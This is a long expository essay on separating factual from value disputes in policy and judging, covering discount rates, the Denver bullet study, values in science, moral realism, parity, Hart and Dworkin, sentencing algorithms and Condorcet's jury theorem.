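Much of the argument over the change is about facts. According to the board's meeting summary (OPTN, 2025), all the lung committee's members were uncomfortable with changing the system then, partly because out-of-order allocation was already falling. Their modelling linked weights above 15 per cent to more deaths on the waiting list. The committee voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, that 15 per cent was the most responsible option if the board insisted on acting, and the board approved it by 30 to 2. The Lung Transplant Foundation warned in *Protect the Future of Lung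 Transplantation* (2026) that more high-risk, hard-to-match patients would die waiting. A study reported by RT found that the change affected nearly 24 per cent of the highest-priority patients.

The network plans to track deaths, distances and out-of-order allocation, and the change will expire after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently. The results should show whether the campaigners were right about deaths, but out-of-order allocation fell before the change, so it will be hard to tell how much the new weights contributed.

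Sinha's objection would still partly stand after those results. He argued that the board had sacrificed fairness to disadvantaged patients to solve an operational problem. If the board insisted on keeping 15 per cent for distance, he wanted it to take the points only from the weight given to children, which would fall from 20 per cent to 15. Monitoring could measure how many more children died under his plan and how many fewer short or type O adults died, but not whether that exchange was fair.

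### How much does the future count?

Governments face a similar choice between people who live at different times. If a warmer climate will do $1 trillion of damage in 100 years, how much should a government spend today to prevent it? Economists usually answer with a *discount rate*, the percentage by which a future dollar loses value for each year of delay. A common formula for it is

*r* = δ + η*g*

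Here *r* is the discount rate and *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person. η (eta) describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. δ (delta) is the rate at which the government discounts people's wellbeing simply because it comes later.

The economist Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate change for the British government in 2006, used a δ of 0.1 per cent, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3 per cent, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 per cent. The American economist William Nordhaus, who criticised the review, is associated with a rate of 5.5 per cent, based on a δ of 1.5 per cent, an η of 2 and growth of 2 per cent. The value of the damage today is $1 trillion divided by (1 + *r*)^100, which is about $249 billion at Stern's rate and $4.7 billion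 at 5.5 per cent. A government that followed Stern would therefore be willing to spend more than fifty times as much.

Some of that gap comes from their different forecasts of growth, and hindsight will reveal who was closer.

| | If growth is 1.3% | If growth is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Stern's δ and η | $249 billion | $125 billion |
| Nordhaus's δ and η | $18 billion | $4.7 billion |

In a hundred years everyone will know how fast the economy grew, and so which column was closer to the truth. They still won't know which row to use, because how much a person born in 2100 should count can't be worked out from growth figures. But part of δ is a question of fact. Stern thought it wrong to count people less because they are born later, and included 0.1 per cent a year only for the chance that humanity will not survive. That adds up to roughly a 10 per cent chance of extinction over a century, which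 is a very uncertain estimate.

In his 2007 review of Stern's work, Nordhaus argued that economists should choose δ and η so that the formula matches the returns people actually get when they save and invest. On this view, the right discount rate is something to measure, and Nordhaus did not claim to know better than Stern how much future people matter.

He had a good reason. If ordinary investments return 5.5 per cent a year, $4.7 billion invested today will grow to $1 trillion in a century. A government that spent $249 billion to prevent $1 trillion of damage would leave future people much poorer than if it had invested the same money for them. Even someone who cares as much about people in 2100 as about people today should prefer the investment, if it is available. Whether it is available is a factual question, because somebody would have to keep the fund intact for a hundred years and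 then pay it to the people who had suffered the damage.

Market returns also reflect only the choices of living people who have money to save. Someone who thinks that the living care too little about their descendants can accept all of Nordhaus's data and still refuse to build that neglect into policy. The data also cannot isolate δ. With growth of 2 per cent, the rate is 5.5 per cent whether δ is 1.5 per cent and η is 2, or δ is 0.1 per cent and η is 2.7.

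Economists disagree about the size of the discount rate and about whether it is a fact or a value. Knowing every past and future interest rate would probably not end that argument, because the two sides disagree about whether market behaviour is evidence of the right rate.

### The Denver police bullet

If most policies mix facts and values, perhaps different people could judge each. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman tried this in Denver and described the results in *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (1976).

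In 1974 Denver's police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point bullets, which expand when they hit someone. The police said their existing bullets did not reliably stop an attacker. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said the new ones would cause terrible injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts, who disagreed about which bullet the city should use. Hammond and Adelman thought the experts were making policy while the politicians were trying to do ballistics, and that each group should return to its own job.

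The researchers first identified three things people cared about in a bullet: how well it stopped an attacker, how badly it injured him, and how much it endangered bystanders. Elected officials and members of the public, including people from both sides of the dispute, then rated imaginary bullets described only by their scores on these three measures. The researchers used the ratings to calculate how much weight each person gave to each measure, and found that the weights varied widely.

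Separately, a panel of firearms, ballistics and medical experts rated 80 real bullets on the same three measures, without being asked which bullet was best. They estimated, for example, the chance that a man shot in the torso would be unable to shoot back, and the chance that he would die within two weeks.

The researchers combined the two sets of judgments by multiplying each bullet's ratings by the weights and adding the results, with injury and danger to bystanders counting against the bullet. Because people's weights differed so much, the researchers gave the three measures equal weight. They found a bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably than the police's existing one without causing worse injuries. The city council and the other parties accepted it, and the police began to use it.

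This impressive result came from separating two questions that both sides had been arguing about together. Both had tended to assume that a bullet could stop people better only by injuring them more. The experts' ratings showed that this was not always true, so part of the dispute had been based on a factual mistake.

The city was also lucky that people who cared mainly about stopping attackers and people who cared mainly about injuries could both prefer the new bullet to the old one without agreeing on how to weight the two concerns. If every bullet with more stopping power had also caused worse injuries, the council would have had to decide how many extra deaths among suspects were acceptable to protect an officer. It could have reached an answer by weighting the two concerns equally, but that would have been as much a value judgment as any other weighting.

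Values also affected the measurements. The chance of death within two weeks is a proxy for the severity of an injury, and it leaves out a man who survives but never walks again. Someone who cared a great deal about lasting disability might have rejected the experts' figures because they measured the wrong thing, even if they were accurate. A person who thought the police should shoot less often could not express that by rating bullets.

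Hammond continued to defend this kind of separation. In *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge: Separating Truth from Justice*, Hammond, Harvey and Hastie (1992) argued that policymakers often fail to use science well because they overlook existing methods for coping with uncertainty in scientific judgments.

### How much evidence is enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot leave values entirely to others. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought the strength required should depend on how bad a mistake would be, so we should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

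Suppose there is a probability *p* that a drug is poisonous. Approving a poisonous drug would do harm *H*, and rejecting a safe one would do harm *h*. Approval has the lower expected harm if *pH* is less than (1 − *p*)*h*, or in other words if

*p* < *h*/(*H* + *h*)

If approving a poison and rejecting a safe drug are equally bad, a scientist should call the drug safe whenever the chance that it is poisonous is below 50 per cent. If approving a poison is 99 times as bad, she should call the drug safe only when that chance is below 1 per cent. Two scientists with the same evidence could therefore disagree about whether it is good enough because they weigh the harms differently.

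Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report that the drug has a 3 per cent chance of being poisonous, and a regulator can decide whether that is too high. The Denver experts did something similar when they estimated the chances of various results without choosing a bullet. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports 3 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3 per cent, so she has still had to decide that the evidence is good enough. This isn't very convincing, because someone can be 3 per cent confident of something without first accepting a theory about her own confidence.

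The philosopher Heather Douglas goes further, arguing that ethical values cannot be kept out of scientific reasoning because scientists have to make uncertain choices long before they reach a final probability. She notes that defenders of "value-free" science had long allowed such values a role in choosing projects and in limiting experiments on people, but wanted to keep them out of the reasoning itself.

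Her best-known example is a 1978 study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists counted the tumours on slides of the rats' livers. Other pathologists examined the same slides in 1980 and again in 1990, and the counts differed. Some slides were borderline, but the pathologists still had to classify them. Counting doubtful cases as cancer makes it more likely that regulators will restrict a harmless dose, while ignoring them makes it more likely that people will be exposed to a harmful one. Someone who later calculates a probability from the counts will be relying on the pathologist's choice, perhaps without knowing it.

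On Douglas's account, values can affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but they cannot take the place of evidence. For example, a pathologist's dislike of the chemical industry would not justify calling a clearly healthy liver cancerous.

Scientists can still do a lot to follow Jeffrey's advice. Suppose that 10 of 50 rats clearly had tumours and 8 more were borderline. The pathologists could report a cancer rate of between 20 and 36 per cent, and the regulator could see how much depended on the doubtful slides. Doing this for every choice would be impractical, since ten independent choices between two options would produce 1,024 analyses. But many choices would hardly affect the answer, and scientists could report the few that did.

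The distinction between contested and unknown decisions still holds despite this argument. The scientists Rudner and Douglas describe need values because they lack facts. If everyone knew which doses of dioxin caused cancer in people, nobody would have to decide how cautiously to read a slide. But governments have to act before they know, and what their experts report as fact may already reflect a judgment about which mistakes are worse.

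The sociologist Allan Mazur hoped that opposing experts could separate the two kinds of dispute themselves. He tried this in an argument about whether high-voltage power lines endangered people's health. He described the attempt in 1979 with Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, two scientists who thought the lines might be dangerous. Experts on one side were to list their factual claims without recommending any action. Their opponents would then say which claims they accepted and which they disputed.

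This can make an argument much clearer. "The lines are unsafe" combines an estimate of the risk with a view about how much risk is acceptable, so two experts could argue about it without discovering which part they disagreed on. They could instead work together to test a claim such as "Mice grow more slowly in an electric field of this strength." But they would still have to decide which claims belong on the list and how much evidence would make them withdraw one, so Douglas's problem would remain on a smaller scale.

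The people affected may also refuse to discuss the facts separately. In the late 1970s Rudy Perpich, the governor of Minnesota, proposed a "science court" to examine the health and safety effects of a power line that farmers were fighting to keep off their land. According to Barry Casper and Paul Wellstone's 1978 account, the farmers wanted the court to consider whether anyone needed the line and whether it was right to take their land for it, and the court never sat.

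## Is there a correct answer when values are disputed?

Two people can know every fact about the burglar, disagree about his four-year sentence, and each think the other is mistaken. One of them might be right even though facts can't settle the dispute, but philosophers disagree about whether such disputes have correct answers. The question matters for verification because nobody can check a sentence against the correct one unless a correct one exists.

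### A fact that nobody can look up

*Moral realists* think that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone believes. On this view, three years might be the just sentence for the burglar even if every judge in the country would give him five. People often argue as if this were true. They give reasons for thinking a sentence too harsh, and when they change their minds they say they used to be wrong. Slavery also seems to have been wrong even when most people accepted it.

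The main objection is that thoughtful people go on disagreeing. If there were moral facts and people could detect them, careful thinkers ought to agree more as they learned more. Persistent disagreement therefore needs explaining, but it doesn't prove that there is no answer, just as the two doctors' argument about chest pain didn't prove that nothing was wrong with the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* mentions disputes that some philosophers consider very deep, such as the one between egalitarians and libertarians about what justice requires, but it adds that philosophers also disagree about how deep these disputes are.

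Realists usually reply that people disagree because they don't know the ordinary facts, fail to imagine other people's lives, or have something to gain. The full-information test rules out the first explanation, so realists have to use the other two to explain any disagreement that remains. David Enoch's *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* (2008) reviews several arguments from disagreement against realism and concludes that some clearly fail, and that others challenge realism but give no reason to think that realists can't answer them.

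If the realists are right, contested decisions are unknown ones whose correct answers are especially hard to establish. The full-information test supplies only ordinary facts, such as what the burglar did after his release. If it also supplied the just sentence, no decision would count as contested. The bank could wait to see whether the shopkeeper repaid, but no later event would settle whether the judge's sentence was just. Even if it was unjust, nobody could demonstrate this to a colleague who weighed desert and deterrence differently.

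### Right by their own standards

Relativists think that both sides of some disputes can be right. In *Faultless disagreement*, the philosopher Max Kölbel used the title phrase for a situation in which one person believes a claim, another believes its opposite, and neither has made a mistake. He listed moral value among the topics where this might happen, but took most of his examples from matters of taste, where he thought the idea was most convincing.

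John MacFarlane's *Relativism and Disagreement* (2006) gives a good reason to doubt that deliciousness is a wholly objective property. People differ strikingly about what is funny or delicious. If deliciousness were wholly objective, most of us would have to be "taste-blind", much as some people are colour-blind, and people don't normally think about each other's tastes this way.

In *Making Sense of Relative Truth* (2005), MacFarlane proposes that whether a claim is true can depend on who is assessing it. "Liquorice is tasty" may be true as assessed by someone who likes liquorice and false as assessed by someone who doesn't. This differs from treating the claim as short for "I like liquorice", which would leave the two people with nothing to disagree about. In his response to Baghramian and Coliva's *Relativism*, MacFarlane points out that on his account the two people can agree that if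 one's claim is accurate, the other's is not.

There is a short argument against faultless disagreement. Suppose one judge believes that four years is too harsh, another believes that it is not, and neither is mistaken. If four years is too harsh, the second judge is mistaken. Since we supposed she is not, four years can't be too harsh. But then the first judge is mistaken, which contradicts the supposition that neither is.

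A relativist can reply that being mistaken also depends on who is assessing, so each judge is mistaken only by the other's standards. This avoids the contradiction, but it makes the disagreement much less faultless, because anyone who takes a view on the disputed sentence has to think that one of the judges is wrong. The philosopher Crispin Wright once tried to rescue the idea of faultless disagreement by revising classical logic. In *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement* (2021), he argued that neither relativism nor his own earlier approach works, and that it would be better to accept that truth can consist in different things in different subjects.

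Relativism is less plausible about punishment than about taste in food. People with different tastes can buy different sweets, but a burglar can serve only one sentence, even if people disagree about what it should be. And people who think it wrong to flog prisoners usually think that those who defend flogging are mistaken.

If relativism is true, a judge's sentence can only be right or wrong by some set of standards, and whoever checks it has to say which standards they are using. One grader might find that a judge passed the right sentence in 90 per cent of her cases, while another, using different standards, might find that she did so in 40 per cent, and both could be correct.

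### Neither better, worse nor equal

Perhaps some options have no correct ranking. Most people assume that if two things are comparable at all, either one is better or they are equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argued that this is false. She started from an argument that other philosophers had used before her, the *small-improvement argument*:

1. A particular career as a lawyer is neither better nor worse than a particular career as a philosopher.
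2. The same legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the philosophical one.
4. If the original careers had been equally good, anything better than one of them would have been better than the other, which contradicts step 3.
5. So the original careers are not equally good, and neither is better.

One objection is that one of the careers may be better, and we can't tell which. Chang replied with an example about coffee and tea. You might find that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not the coffee. You know how they taste to you, so you aren't missing any information. This is convincing for drinks, but people have much less authority over which of two criminal sentences is more just. For harder cases, she imagined a committee that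 studies the work of two philosophers in great detail and concludes that neither shows more talent. The committee has some evidence for its conclusion, but it could still have overlooked something.

The argument leaves open whether the two careers are incomparable. Chang thought that at least some such pairs can be compared. She supposed that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that they were not equally creative. She then imagined a series of sculptors from Michelangelo down to Talentlessi, who is very bad, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. If a small change in one respect can't make two comparable artists incomparable, Mozart must also be comparable with the next sculptor up, and so on up to Michelangelo. She concluded that Mozart and Michelangelo are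 *on a par*, which is a fourth way for two things to compare, besides better, worse and equal.

Many philosophers, including John Broome, think such cases are only vague. There may be no exact point at which one career becomes better than another, just as there is no exact number of hairs that stops a man from being bald. Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, replied that we can settle whether a borderline man is bald by stipulating that he is, but stipulating that banking is a better career than interior design won't tell us how the two compare. She thought this held even when little was at stake, as when a teacher compares two children's finger paintings. Her opponents could say that stipulation works only for vague questions that don't involve values, but they would need to explain why.

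The small-improvement argument seems plausible for some criminal sentences. Suppose neither two years in prison nor a year in a secure clinic seems a better sentence for the burglar. Moving him to a prison ten miles nearer his children would be a small improvement, but it would be odd if that made prison the right choice. So the two original sentences were probably not exactly equal. If they are on a par, a checker could still call twenty years in prison a mistake, because it is worse than either, but could not fault a judge for choosing prison over the clinic. The ground truth for the case would then be a set of acceptable sentences.

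Scores like those for organ patients cannot represent parity. In the liver example, Ann scored 5 + *w* and Ben scored 20, so they tie if *w* is exactly 15, and one more day of life for Ben would then put him first. The surgeons could instead let *w* be anything from 10 to 20, and rank one patient above the other only if that patient scored higher at every value. Ann would then score between 15 and 25, so even an extra year would not put Ben ahead. This method would suit both people who think the comparison is vague and people who believe in parity, but they would have to agree on the range.

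### When the law runs out

A judge also has to ask what the law requires, and that question might have an answer even if the moral one does not. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought the law often gives no single answer. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he pointed out that general rules have clear cases and doubtful ones. A rule against vehicles in the park obviously bans cars, but it is unclear whether it bans a child's electric toy car. When the rules do not settle a case, Hart argued, the judge has *discretion*. She should choose sensibly, but the law does not require either choice.

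A case is *indeterminate* if the governing standard does not require a single result. An *error* is a decision that conflicts with the result the standard requires. On Hart's view, a judge applying a rule that bans vehicles from a park makes no legal error whether she allows a toy car or excludes it.

The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that Hart had overlooked much of the law. In 1967 he discussed a New York case from 1889 in which a young man had murdered his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance under the will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him inherit, because people should not profit from their own wrongs. Dworkin argued that principles like this are part of the law, so judges still have something to apply when no rule seems to settle a case. According to The New Republic's *Virtues and Verdicts*, he asked judges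 to find the principle that fits past rulings and justifies them by putting them in the best light. He thought that under this method a case would nearly always have one right answer, although judges might fail to find it.

Two able judges can follow Dworkin's method and still disagree, because past rulings may fit several principles and people have different ideas about which is best. Dworkin's supporters can reply that a question may have a right answer even if nobody can prove it. According to a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association, the legal philosopher Stephen Guest defended the right-answer thesis by appealing to David Hume's principle that facts alone never establish what ought to be. If the principle is right, disagreement among judges can't by itself establish that no answer is better than the others. But the principle gives no reason to think that there is only one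 best answer either.

Hart would probably have said that the four unranked purposes in section 3553(a) give a judge discretion within the limits set by the rest of the law. She would make an error if she exceeded the legal maximum, but not just by choosing four years for the burglar when a colleague would have chosen five. Under Dworkin's method, she would look for the weighting of the four purposes that best justifies how courts have sentenced in the past. Five years could then be an error even if no appeal court would overturn it. To detect the error, a checker would have to work through the whole argument again, more soundly than the judge did.

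The moral and legal questions can have different answers. Someone could agree with Hart that the law permits anything from two to six years and still believe, as a moral realist, that three years is the only just sentence.

### Does a sentencing machine need a right answer?

Frej Klem Thomsen (2020) argued in *Iudicium ex Machinae* that a well-designed algorithm would come closer to the just sentence than human judges do. He wanted people to program the algorithm to follow a theory of just sentencing rather than have it learn from old cases, because court records don't show which sentences were just, and he thought that courts generally punish too severely. Judges would still decide matters such as whether a case had mitigating circumstances, and the algorithm would then weigh all the factors more consistently than a person could.

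This argument assumes that each case has a just sentence. Thomsen replied to sceptics that their objection defeats itself, because if there are no right answers in ethics, it can't be morally wrong to let a machine pass sentence. He was right, but the same scepticism would also defeat his own argument. If no sentence is just, the machine can't come closer to a just one, and there is no moral reason to use it.

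Someone can believe that it is wrong to imprison an innocent man, or to give a burglar fifty years, without believing that every burglary has exactly one just sentence. This more limited doubt is harder to answer, and someone who holds it can consistently object that the machine's answer is too precise. The machine might still help keep sentences within an acceptable range, but its advantage in weighing many factors would matter less if several answers were equally defensible.

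The legal scholar Vincent Chiao has suggested comparing sentencing machines with existing courts rather than with an ideal no court has achieved. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter in the same book as his argument, replies that we can't tell whether a change is an improvement without knowing what ideal we are aiming for. The chapter therefore compares human and machine judges by how well they can make a legitimate decision.

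We can sometimes tell that one decision is better than another without knowing what the ideal decision would be. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that we can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing which is the highest in the world. Similarly, most people would think it an improvement if a machine stopped courts from giving longer sentences to defendants whose cases came up late in the day, whatever they thought the ideal sentence was. But comparing mountains this way requires agreement that height is what matters, and people don't always agree on what matters in sentencing. If a machine cut the usual sentence for burglary from four years to two, some people would call it progress and others a failure. Supporters of the cut wouldn't need a complete theory of the ideal sentence, but they would have to say why shorter was better.

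### Would an objective answer help?

*The Irrelevance of Moral Objectivity*, by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (1992), argues that moral truth makes no difference to whether judges' moral decisions are arbitrary. Scientists who disagree usually share some ideas about what evidence would settle the matter, but people who disagree about justice also disagree about how to recognise the right answer. So even if there is a moral truth, a judge can act only on her opinion of it, and the people who reject that opinion are in the same position as if there were no moral truth.

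Suppose the just sentence for a burglar really is three years, and three judges recommend two, three and six. In a world without moral facts, the same judges might give the same recommendations for the same reasons. Nobody could tell from what happened in court which world they were in. In either world, a company that wanted to score a sentencing machine against the right answer would have to use somebody's opinion as that answer.

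Waldron's argument about verification is therefore strong, but moral truth could still matter in other ways. If three years is the just sentence, a man who serves six has suffered an injustice, even if nobody can prove it. The judges would also have something to discover, and some ways of deciding might be better at discovering it. Suppose that 101 judges choose independently between two sentences, one of which is just. If each judge has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the just one, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, but if each has a 40 per cent chance, that falls to about 2 per cent. So even if realism is true, the judges need some other reason to think that they are more likely to be right than wrong.

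Legal training might not provide that reason. *Judges as moral reasoners* (2009), another of Waldron's papers, considers the possibility that judges have no special skill at moral questions about rights. He thought the problem would be the institutions they work in and their role there, not moral ineptitude. Disagreement about rights was already one of the assumptions of his paper *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), which concerns whether judges should be able to strike down laws.

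### A judge who doubts her own theory

In *The Uncertain Judge*, the legal scholar Courtney Cox (2023) asked what a judge should do when she knows all the relevant facts, laws and theories of judging but still doesn't know which theory to follow. Settling disagreements between people would not remove this normative uncertainty. Suppose all nine judges on a court have 55 per cent confidence in one theory of punishment and 45 per cent in another. If each votes for the theory she thinks more likely, the vote will be unanimous, but each judge will still think there is a 45 per cent chance that they were wrong. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) made a similar point about self-driving cars. Even if everyone agreed, and engineers could make the car do exactly what people wanted, people might not know what they wanted it to do in a crash.

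Cox thinks it is irrational for the judge to simply follow the theory she considers most likely to be true. In one of Cox's examples, someone who wants to harm your friend asks you for the friend's secret. You could protect your friend equally well by lying or by saying something true but misleading. You think lying is probably permissible, but you are certain that misleading is. Your favourite theory permits you to lie, but you should mislead, because it works just as well and carries no risk of doing wrong. This is an instance of *dominance*, the principle that you should not choose an option if another is at least as good on every theory you take seriously and better on at least one.

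Following a favourite theory also ignores how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the judge is 55 per cent confident that only the results of punishment matter, and 45 per cent confident that nobody should ever get more than he deserves. On the first theory, six years for the burglar is better than four by a small amount *g*. On the second, it is a serious injustice, worse by an amount *L*. She should choose four years if

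0.45*L* > 0.55*g*

or in other words if *L* is more than about 1.2 times *g*. If the gain is tiny and the injustice is terrible, she should choose four years even though she thinks the theory that favours six is more likely to be true.

This calculation puts *L* and *g* on the same scale, and it is unclear how anyone could do that. The first theory might measure burglaries prevented, while the second measures undeserved punishment. The judge needs to know how many prevented burglaries would offset a given amount of undeserved punishment, and neither theory provides the answer. Cox notes that Broome has called this problem "devastating", and she does not claim to have solved it. She thinks it is harder for judges than for other people because their decisions bind later courts.

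Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, reject this approach. They think what a person should do depends on what is actually right, so doubts about moral theories are no reason to hedge. Their view avoids the problem of exchange rates, but a judge who doesn't know what is right will find it hard to use.

Thomsen thought that a machine could do the hedging. In his example, people are 45 per cent confident in a theory that recommends 30 days in prison, 30 per cent confident in one that recommends 180, and 25 per cent confident in one that recommends 135. The weighted average is about 101 days. He acknowledged that a proper model would also have to consider how bad each theory thinks it is to depart from its recommendation. That can change the result enormously:

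| How bad each theory considers a departure | Sentence with the lowest expected badness |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the square of the number of days | 101 days |
| In proportion to the number of days | 135 days |
| In proportion to the number of days, but twice as bad for a day too many as for a day too few | 30 days |

Thomsen thought that under many theories, excessive punishment does count as worse than excessive leniency. He also doubted that governments should build such a machine at all, because politicians who wanted to seem tough on crime would probably influence the theory it followed.

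Cox is more worried about machines that follow only one theory. Designers usually have to give a machine its objective in advance, and if they pick one theory, they make the same mistakes as a judge who follows her favourite. The machine could take moral risks for no benefit, and it would ignore how terrible its decisions might be if another theory were true. Cox therefore rejects the claim that people are entitled only to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it, because that assumes somebody knows what "better" means. Designers could avoid picking a single theory by building in several, as Thomsen suggests. But before the machine could choose between 30 days and 135, they would have to set its confidence in each theory and specify how much worse it is to punish someone too much than too little.

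## Does agreement with an authority show that a decision is correct?

Suppose a trial judge sentences a burglar to four years, and three senior judges who read the same file independently would have given him the same sentence. Some people would say that the senior judges' decision makes four years the right sentence. Others would treat it as evidence, like a second doctor's opinion on a diagnosis, and weigh it by how reliable the senior judges are. Or the decision might only settle how long the burglar will spend in prison, because someone has to decide. In that case, the agreement shows that the sentence would probably survive an appeal to those judges, but not whether he deserved it.

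These claims are easy to confuse, because the same court often has the last word and a reputation for good judgment.

### Can a verdict make an answer right?

Thomas Hobbes seems to come close to this view in Part I of *Leviathan* (1651), where he compared reasoning to adding up an account. Even professionals make mistakes in arithmetic, so no person's or group's reasoning guarantees the right total. When two people disagree about an account, they must therefore agree to let an arbitrator's reasoning stand in for "right Reason" and accept his ruling, or they will come to blows or never settle it. Hobbes thought the same was true of every kind of debate. He criticized people who demand that reason itself decide, because they usually mean their own reasoning. He compared them to a card player who, after trumps have been chosen, wants to use as trumps whichever suit he holds most of.

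But Hobbes did not think the arbitrator's ruling changes the sum. He wrote in the same passage that an account is not correct just because a great many people have unanimously approved it. If the arbitrator rules that 17 and 25 make 43, the total is still 42, though the parties may have to pay as if it were 43.

Hobbes made a stronger claim about values in the next chapter of *Leviathan*. He wrote that nothing is simply good or evil in itself, and that people who disagree about good and evil can appoint an arbitrator and make his decision the rule. If Hobbes was right, there is no correct sentence for the burglar apart from the one the arbitrator chooses.

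The American philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, explained more precisely when a procedure can make its own result right. He began with people dividing a cake. If equal shares are fair, they can let one person cut the cake and take the last piece, since he will cut it equally to get as much as he can. Rawls called this *perfect procedural justice*, because the standard for the right result does not depend on the procedure, and the procedure is sure to meet it. A criminal trial is an example of *imperfect procedural justice*. It should convict only the guilty, but even a properly conducted trial sometimes convicts an innocent person.

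In *pure procedural justice*, there is no standard for the right result apart from the procedure itself. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, any final distribution of the money is fair, or at least not unfair, and nobody could have worked out in advance who ought to end up with it.

The trial that decides whether the burglar broke into the house is clearly imperfect procedural justice. His sentence is harder to classify. A moral realist who thinks three years is the just sentence will say the sentencing hearing can get it wrong too. Someone who thinks there is no just sentence until the judge pronounces one might compare the hearing to a fair bet. But hardly anyone would accept fifty years for stealing a television on the grounds that the hearing was fair, so most people must be using some independent standard. A more plausible, mixed view is that this standard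 rules out the extremes and a fair hearing settles the rest. Rawls made a similar allowance when writing about how a society distributes income. He wanted a social system whose outcome would be just whatever it was, "at least so long as it is within a certain range".

He added that a fair procedure makes its result fair only if people actually carry it out. Almost any distribution of money could have come from fair bets, so a thief can't defend his takings by saying he might have won them. Similarly, if Ann and Ben have equal claims to a liver and the surgeon decides to toss a coin, she can't skip the toss and give Ann the liver on the grounds that Ann might have won. If a fair hearing is what makes a sentence right, then a computer that perfectly predicts the hearing's result still hasn't given the burglar a fair hearing.

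### Final but mistaken

In chapter 7 of *The Concept of Law*, H. L. A. Hart used an analogy with games to reply to the idea that a verdict makes an answer right. Suppose a basketball player scores from behind the three-point line, the official scorer records two points, and the player's team loses by one. If the scorer's ruling is final, the team has lost. But the shot was worth three points, and anyone who saw it and knows the rules can say so. As *Final But Not Infallible* (1998) explains, Hart accepted that the scorer's announcement fixes the score for the game. He thought the ruling was still open to criticism, because the scorer has a duty to apply the scoring rule as well as he can.

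Hart contrasted ordinary games with an imaginary one he called "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. The scorer in that game can't be right or wrong. In an ordinary game, a scorer who is unsure about a shot considers where the player's feet were. Predicting his own ruling would not help him. Hart thought players could accept some mistakes, but if the scorer constantly ignored the rule and everyone went along with it, they would no longer be playing the same game.

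In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Allen* (1953), which concerned federal courts' power to re-examine the convictions of state prisoners, Justice Robert Jackson wrote of his own court, "We are not final because we are infallible ..." Jackson thought the Court could be wrong, though people sometimes quote him as if he meant the opposite. He had just written that a "super-Supreme Court" would reverse a substantial proportion of the Court's own reversals of state courts. He attributed such reversals to differences in outlook between the people on different courts, and said they did not prove that justice was better done. Hart would have agreed that the Court was final, but would not have called it infallible.

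Kristan's *A Paradox of Hart's Fallible Finality* points out a problem with Hart's position. Suppose a court wrongly rules that a tenant owes £1,000, and no further appeal is possible. The law now requires officials to collect the money, so it is legally correct for them to do something that is not legally correct. A natural reply is that what the court should have ruled and what officials should do once it has ruled are separate questions. Kristan considers three solutions and concludes that none of them supports separating finality from infallibility. Separating the two questions still seems good enough for the basketball game, where the team can accept that it lost and also complain that the scorer miscounted.

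The analogy works less well when the scoring rule does not settle the score. Hart accepted that the law sometimes fails to settle a case too, but *Hart on Judicial Discretion* notes that he denied this turned judges' work into scorer's discretion. Still, if the law permits either four years or five for the burglar, two judges who both choose four have not shown that five would be an error.

### When is a verdict evidence?

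The 101 judges in the previous section, each with a 60 per cent chance of choosing the just sentence, had a majority that was right about 98 per cent of the time. This figure comes from the *jury theorem*, which the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people, *n*, vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, and they choose independently. If *p* is above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as *n* grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If *p* is below one half, the majority becomes more likely to be wrong. The probability that the majority is right is

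P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

Here *k* is the number of people who choose correctly and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people from *n*. With three judges and *p* at 0.6, the chance that all three are right is 0.216 and the chance that exactly two are right is 0.432, so the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. With nine judges, this rises to 73 per cent. With 101 judges, about 61 are right on average. The standard deviation, which measures how much that number typically varies, is √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 5. The majority is wrong when fewer than 51 judges are right, which is about two standard deviations below average and happens roughly 2 per cent of the time.

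The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (1986) used the theorem in *Unpacking the Court* to explain why appeal courts might benefit from having several judges. They noted that it applies only when voters are trying to discover something. When three stewards at a horse race vote on whether one jockey cut off another, they are trying to find out whether she did, so their vote can be inaccurate. When a parent lets three children vote on whether to see a film or play miniature golf, the votes matter because they express what the children want, and it makes little sense to call the result inaccurate unless the children misreport their preferences.

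The calculation therefore needs a standard of rightness that does not depend on the vote. If "the right sentence" meant the one that most of the judges chose, the majority would be right every time, even if all 101 judges decided by tossing a coin. The 60 per cent would then only measure how often a judge agreed with the majority.

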